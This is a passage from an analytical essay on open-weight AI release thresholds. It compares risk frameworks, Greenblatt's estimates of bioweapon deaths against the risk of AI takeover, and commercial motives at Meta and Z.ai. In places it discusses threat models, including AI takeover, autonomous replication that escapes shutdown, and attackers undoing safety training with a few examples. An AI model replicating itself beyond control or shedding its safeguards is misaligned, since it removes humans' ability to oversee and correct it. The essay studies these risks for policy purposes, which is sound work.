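| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber attacks | Suspend the release |

The red lines come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the yellow zone, the developer of a closed model would normally rely on controls that don't work on a downloaded copy, such as checking customers' identities. Tse and colleagues report that attackers can undo safety training with a few harmful examples, and can even get the model to write them. Training on just ten unrelated examples has defeated some methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Risk estimates for open models are therefore more uncertain than those for closed ones, and developers should report that uncertainty.

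Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right form of access, but don't say which zone the model was in. The staged access fits the yellow zone. Publishing the weights afterwards is much harder to place, because from then on nothing restricted who could use the model. Their definition allows full release only if the risk from modified versions is broadly acceptable, and Z.ai would have to show that this was true of a model that nearly matched the best American ones at hacking. Z.ai is also judging its own release, and the framework relies on an overall judgement, with no fixed score that an outsider could check.

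The framework uses a different standard to set the amount of testing, which depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them needs the most thorough tests, plus an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one that is far behind needs only simple ones. This keeps the burden on small developers low. But when the best models improve quickly, one that is far behind them could still be able to break into a hospital's computers. The red lines should catch such a model if the simple tests are good enough to show that it has crossed one.

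Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely than closed release does. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Greenblatt, by contrast, treats loss of control as the deciding issue.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons. He estimated that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models had it and their safeguards worked well.

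Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a catastrophe. Greenblatt puts the deaths from covid-19 at about 30 million and thinks such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than covid-19. He considers the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many people would try to cause one.

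A commenter on the post pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause enormous damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk a good deal, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce a probability this small. An estimate of 0.33% a year implies about one such pandemic every 300 years, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence against it.

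He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. He would oppose release on those grounds alone. But he thought there was roughly a 30% chance that AI systems would take control from humanity, and that perhaps 20% of people would die from this and other effects of AI. Open models could reduce that danger by helping outside researchers study AI safety and by showing the public what AI can do. He concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the deaths that release would cause.

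He did not recommend publishing such models. He described doing so as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and thought a company that published one without the approval of an impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. He advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover to press companies to test their models properly and keep their safety promises, rather than campaign against open models at this level of capability.

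### The assumptions behind Greenblatt's conclusion

This argument depends mostly on the size of the later danger. Suppose the open models cause 100,000 deaths a year for five years, or 500,000 in all. For a world population of 8 billion, the table shows how much they would have to reduce the later danger to prevent as many deaths as they cause.

| Share of people expected to die because of advanced AI | Expected deaths | Reduction needed |
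|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt's figure) | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
| 2% | 160 million | 0.3% |
| 0.02% | 1.6 million | 31% |

On Greenblatt's figure, open models need to remove only one part in 3,200 of the later danger. If that danger were a thousand times smaller, they would need to remove nearly a third of it, and it is hard to believe they would. Two people could therefore agree completely about biological weapons and still reach opposite conclusions about open weights because they disagree about the size of the later danger.

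The later danger is so large that it also matters a great deal whether open models reduce it at all. If they increased it by one part in 3,200, they would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them. Greenblatt says this could happen because open models help outsiders make AI more capable as well as safer. Another commenter suggested that a government such as North Korea's, which probably can't build a frontier model, could retrain a published one for its own purposes. Greenblatt thinks the net effect is good, but this is the weakest point in the argument, and he says he has not fully justified it.

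He also assumes that governments and AI companies will handle the later risks badly. If he expected them to do well, he would no longer think the deaths worth accepting, because there would be less danger for open models to remove. He would also be less willing to accept the deaths if safety researchers had better access to closed models.

Other measures would strengthen the case for openness by making release less deadly. Greenblatt thinks removing information about viruses from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. Much better checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk, at least until AI can help experts design new weapons. He would expect any company that publishes a model at this level to filter its data and argue publicly for such checks.

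### Where Greenblatt would stop

Greenblatt thinks open weights will probably become harmful when models can either speed up AI research significantly or replicate and adapt autonomously. A significant speedup might mean that algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, so that a year's progress takes eight months. Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model can copy itself to new computers, obtain what it needs to keep running and adjust to obstacles without human help.

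Both abilities bear on AI takeover, the danger Greenblatt cares about most. An open model that speeds up AI research speeds it up for everyone, including people who take no precautions. If a model can spread by itself, its developer can't shut down the copies. Beyond this level, publishing weights could therefore increase the risk of takeover instead of reducing it, though Greenblatt does not spell out his reasons. His limit comes well after models can help amateurs make weapons, which is where a limit based only on misuse would come.

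He is less sure about models that significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he thinks publishing them would probably be harmful too. He would also oppose a release that revealed important secret advances in how to build AI.

If researchers had basically solved alignment, he might change his mind and favour opening highly capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons. Tse and colleagues' thresholds can also rise, but they depend on how well society can cope with misuse.

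Greenblatt did not think people needed to campaign for his limit. He guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish models that could do these things. But he allowed that a company might underestimate its model, or might have a business reason to publish a model however capable it was.

### Lambert's case for the lag

Nathan Lambert opposes bans on open models but is glad that they trail closed ones. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a delay of 6 to 18 months was "a total blessing". In his view, the delay gives people time to see what the newest models can do and still leaves room for a useful open ecosystem.

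He recalled similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and said the alarm had passed both times, but he found the danger from Mythos more tangible. He accepted that hacking might be "a red line" beyond which publishing a language model becomes morally grey, and thought that open image models had already crossed such a line by letting people make fake sexual images of others.

He took some comfort from the cost of running such a model, which he guessed would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day. He thought it would therefore mainly help attackers who were already skilled and well funded. This now looks too optimistic. GLM-5.3 shared Mythos Preview's strength at building attacks about five months after Anthropic's announcement, a shorter delay than any he had welcomed. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, runs on eight somewhat newer chips.

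By July, Lambert (2026) expected the American government to act against open models within six months. In *6 months to live for open models*, he predicted a ban or an indefinite delay for any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. He thought this would be a mistake because, if China did not ban the same models, criminals could still download them and the ban would mainly hurt law-abiding American companies. He wrote that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and that the world was not close to one.

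Lambert also argued that a closed interface does not guarantee safety, since outsiders had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small group. In his view, if a model has a truly dangerous ability, the only coherent course is to keep the model off any service that people can query directly. This is a fair criticism of closed developers, but it also implies that the public should have no access to a model above some level of capability, which would presumably rule out publishing its weights.

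In the meantime, he relies on developers' own caution. He describes China as very sensitive to risk and points out that Z.ai is publicly traded, which exposes it to many kinds of pressure. A month later, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is slight evidence for his view.

The weakness in Lambert's position is that nobody is responsible for maintaining the lag in open models that he welcomes. It exists because closed laboratories have more money and chips, and it could shrink or disappear in a particular skill without anyone deciding it should. In April he asked for better measurements of how far open models trail in hacking, and for that skill alone to be monitored, or regulated if necessary. Such a narrow limit would fit his other views better than hoping the lag will last.

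### Supporters who name no limit

The companies behind the July 2026 letter asked for protection against demonstrated harms without saying when they would stop publishing. Reflection AI, a US open-model developer that had not yet launched a model, made a more careful request, according to a news report quoted in Lambert's July essay. At a June meeting about how a US government programme would treat open models, the company's representative asked for exemptions based on the models' capabilities. Such an exemption has to stop at some level of capability, so the company seems to have accepted that some open models would need review.

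Brooks, formerly of Stability AI, objects to thresholds more fundamentally. As the title of his 2025 essay indicates, he does not want precaution to keep open models behind the frontier. A company that withholds every model above a certain level of danger considers what criminals might do with the weights, but not what happens when everybody else has to rent AI from a handful of firms, the danger that worries Brooks most.

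This is a good objection to thresholds that count only harm, and it probably applies to Meta's written framework. It doesn't apply to Greenblatt's position, because he weighed the benefits of openness as well as the deaths.

Brooks would accept a rule requiring independent experts to evaluate a model before its release. But an evaluation is useful mainly if its result could change what the developer does. Anyone who accepts the evaluation for that reason has accepted a threshold, even if nobody has specified it yet.

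### What sets off each limit

Some limits depend on a model's absolute capability. Others depend on how the model compares with the frontier, whether society is ready, or whether researchers have solved alignment.

| Who | Limit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, in writing | Hold back a model that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, unless safeguards work | Absolute capability |
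| Meta, in practice | Keep the most advanced model closed | Position relative to Meta's own best model |
| Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 | Wait about two weeks | Absolute capability started the delay, and the calendar ended it |
| Tse and colleagues | Suspend or restrict a release that society cannot absorb | Absolute capability and society's readiness |
| Greenblatt | Stop at 1.5 times faster AI research or autonomous replication | Absolute capability, and possibly solved alignment |
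| Lambert | Welcome the lag, with a possible red line for hacking | Mainly position relative to the frontier |
| Toner | Do not count on adaptation if the buffer is too short | Society's readiness |
| Brooks and the letter's signatories | None stated | Nothing |

Supporters who seem to agree today could disagree sharply later. Suppose a closed model in 2027 can design a new virus, and two years later an open developer wants to publish a model with the same skill. Under Meta's practice, the developer could publish it, because by then the developer would have a better model. Lambert's support for the lag between closed and open models gives no reason to object either. Under an absolute limit, the model would still be too dangerous, however old the skill was. Tse and colleagues would ask whether vaccines, DNA checks and other defences had improved enough in the meantime.

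Limits based on how a model ranks against others are the easiest to apply, since a company always knows which of its models is the best. But they only delay releases without capping the capabilities that eventually become public, and a dangerous skill may be just as dangerous two years later. An absolute limit does cap those capabilities, but only for developers who accept it. Once someone else has published an equally capable model, keeping to the limit prevents little harm.

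A limit based on readiness avoids both problems in principle, because it forbids release only until the defences work. But readiness is hard to measure. Testers can give a model 70 hacking tasks and count how many it completes, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a country's hospitals are ready for it, so a company that wants to publish can easily persuade itself that the hospitals are ready.

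Only solved alignment could make an extremely capable model safer to publish than a somewhat weaker one is today. It would do little to prevent misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a murderer. Greenblatt therefore makes his change of mind depend on biological weapons as well.

### Whether business explains the limits

Some of these limits are also good for business. Meta's new AI group began to prioritise proprietary models that the company could charge people to use, according to *Zuckerberg AI*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in Jewish World Review. *Life After Llama* describes the closed model Muse Spark as an attempt to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. A company in that position has a commercial reason to sell its best model and give away an older one, whether or not the best one is dangerous.

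According to Lambert, the licence for Muse Spark Open requires a company that uses the model in its products and has total revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. Products that use the model must also display the words "Built with Muse". These terms protect Meta's income and brand but would not deter criminals. The licence also includes an acceptable use policy, but Lambert expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

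European law gives Meta a further reason to open its weaker models. Kitson reports that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. Models that do pose such risks must follow all the rules, whatever their licence. Constantin observes that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Muse Glimmer could presumably qualify because it has a standard open-source licence, but Muse Spark Open may not because of its restrictions. The exemption would offer little for Muse Wonder, because a model that strong would probably count as a systemic risk.

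Safety may still be part of Meta's reason. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and accepted a slightly lower score for it, which a company interested only in sales might not have done. Verdict reports that Meta also assessed Muse Glimmer specifically for open release in every relevant risk category. But safety and profit both lead to the same choice, so what Meta publishes doesn't reveal which of them decided it.

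Z.ai's motives are mixed too. The delay let it present itself as responsible, and warning that a model is almost too good at hacking is good publicity. But the company released the weights two weeks later, though it could have kept selling exclusive access. Commercial interest explains the delay better than it explains the release, unless Z.ai expected to gain more from users and reputation than from selling access.

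Commercial interests can also lead a company to publish more than is safe. Lambert urged Meta and Microsoft to open strong models because doing so would make AI cheap and so increase demand for the other things they sell. That reason does not weaken as models become more dangerous. A company that closes its best model for profit could open it for the same reason when the market changes, and Meta has already changed its policy twice in two years.

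Greenblatt's limit is the hardest to explain by commercial interest. He would tolerate open models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, which a closed laboratory would not want a safety researcher to say. He would also oppose open release at a level of capability where open developers might still want to publish. His position therefore doesn't serve either group very well, although one commenter dismissed AI safety work in general as serving the interests of companies and their shareholders.

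Meta could remove much of the doubt about its motives by saying whether Muse Wonder crossed any of the thresholds in its framework and publishing the evidence. If the model crossed none of them, Meta would have to give another reason for keeping the weights private.
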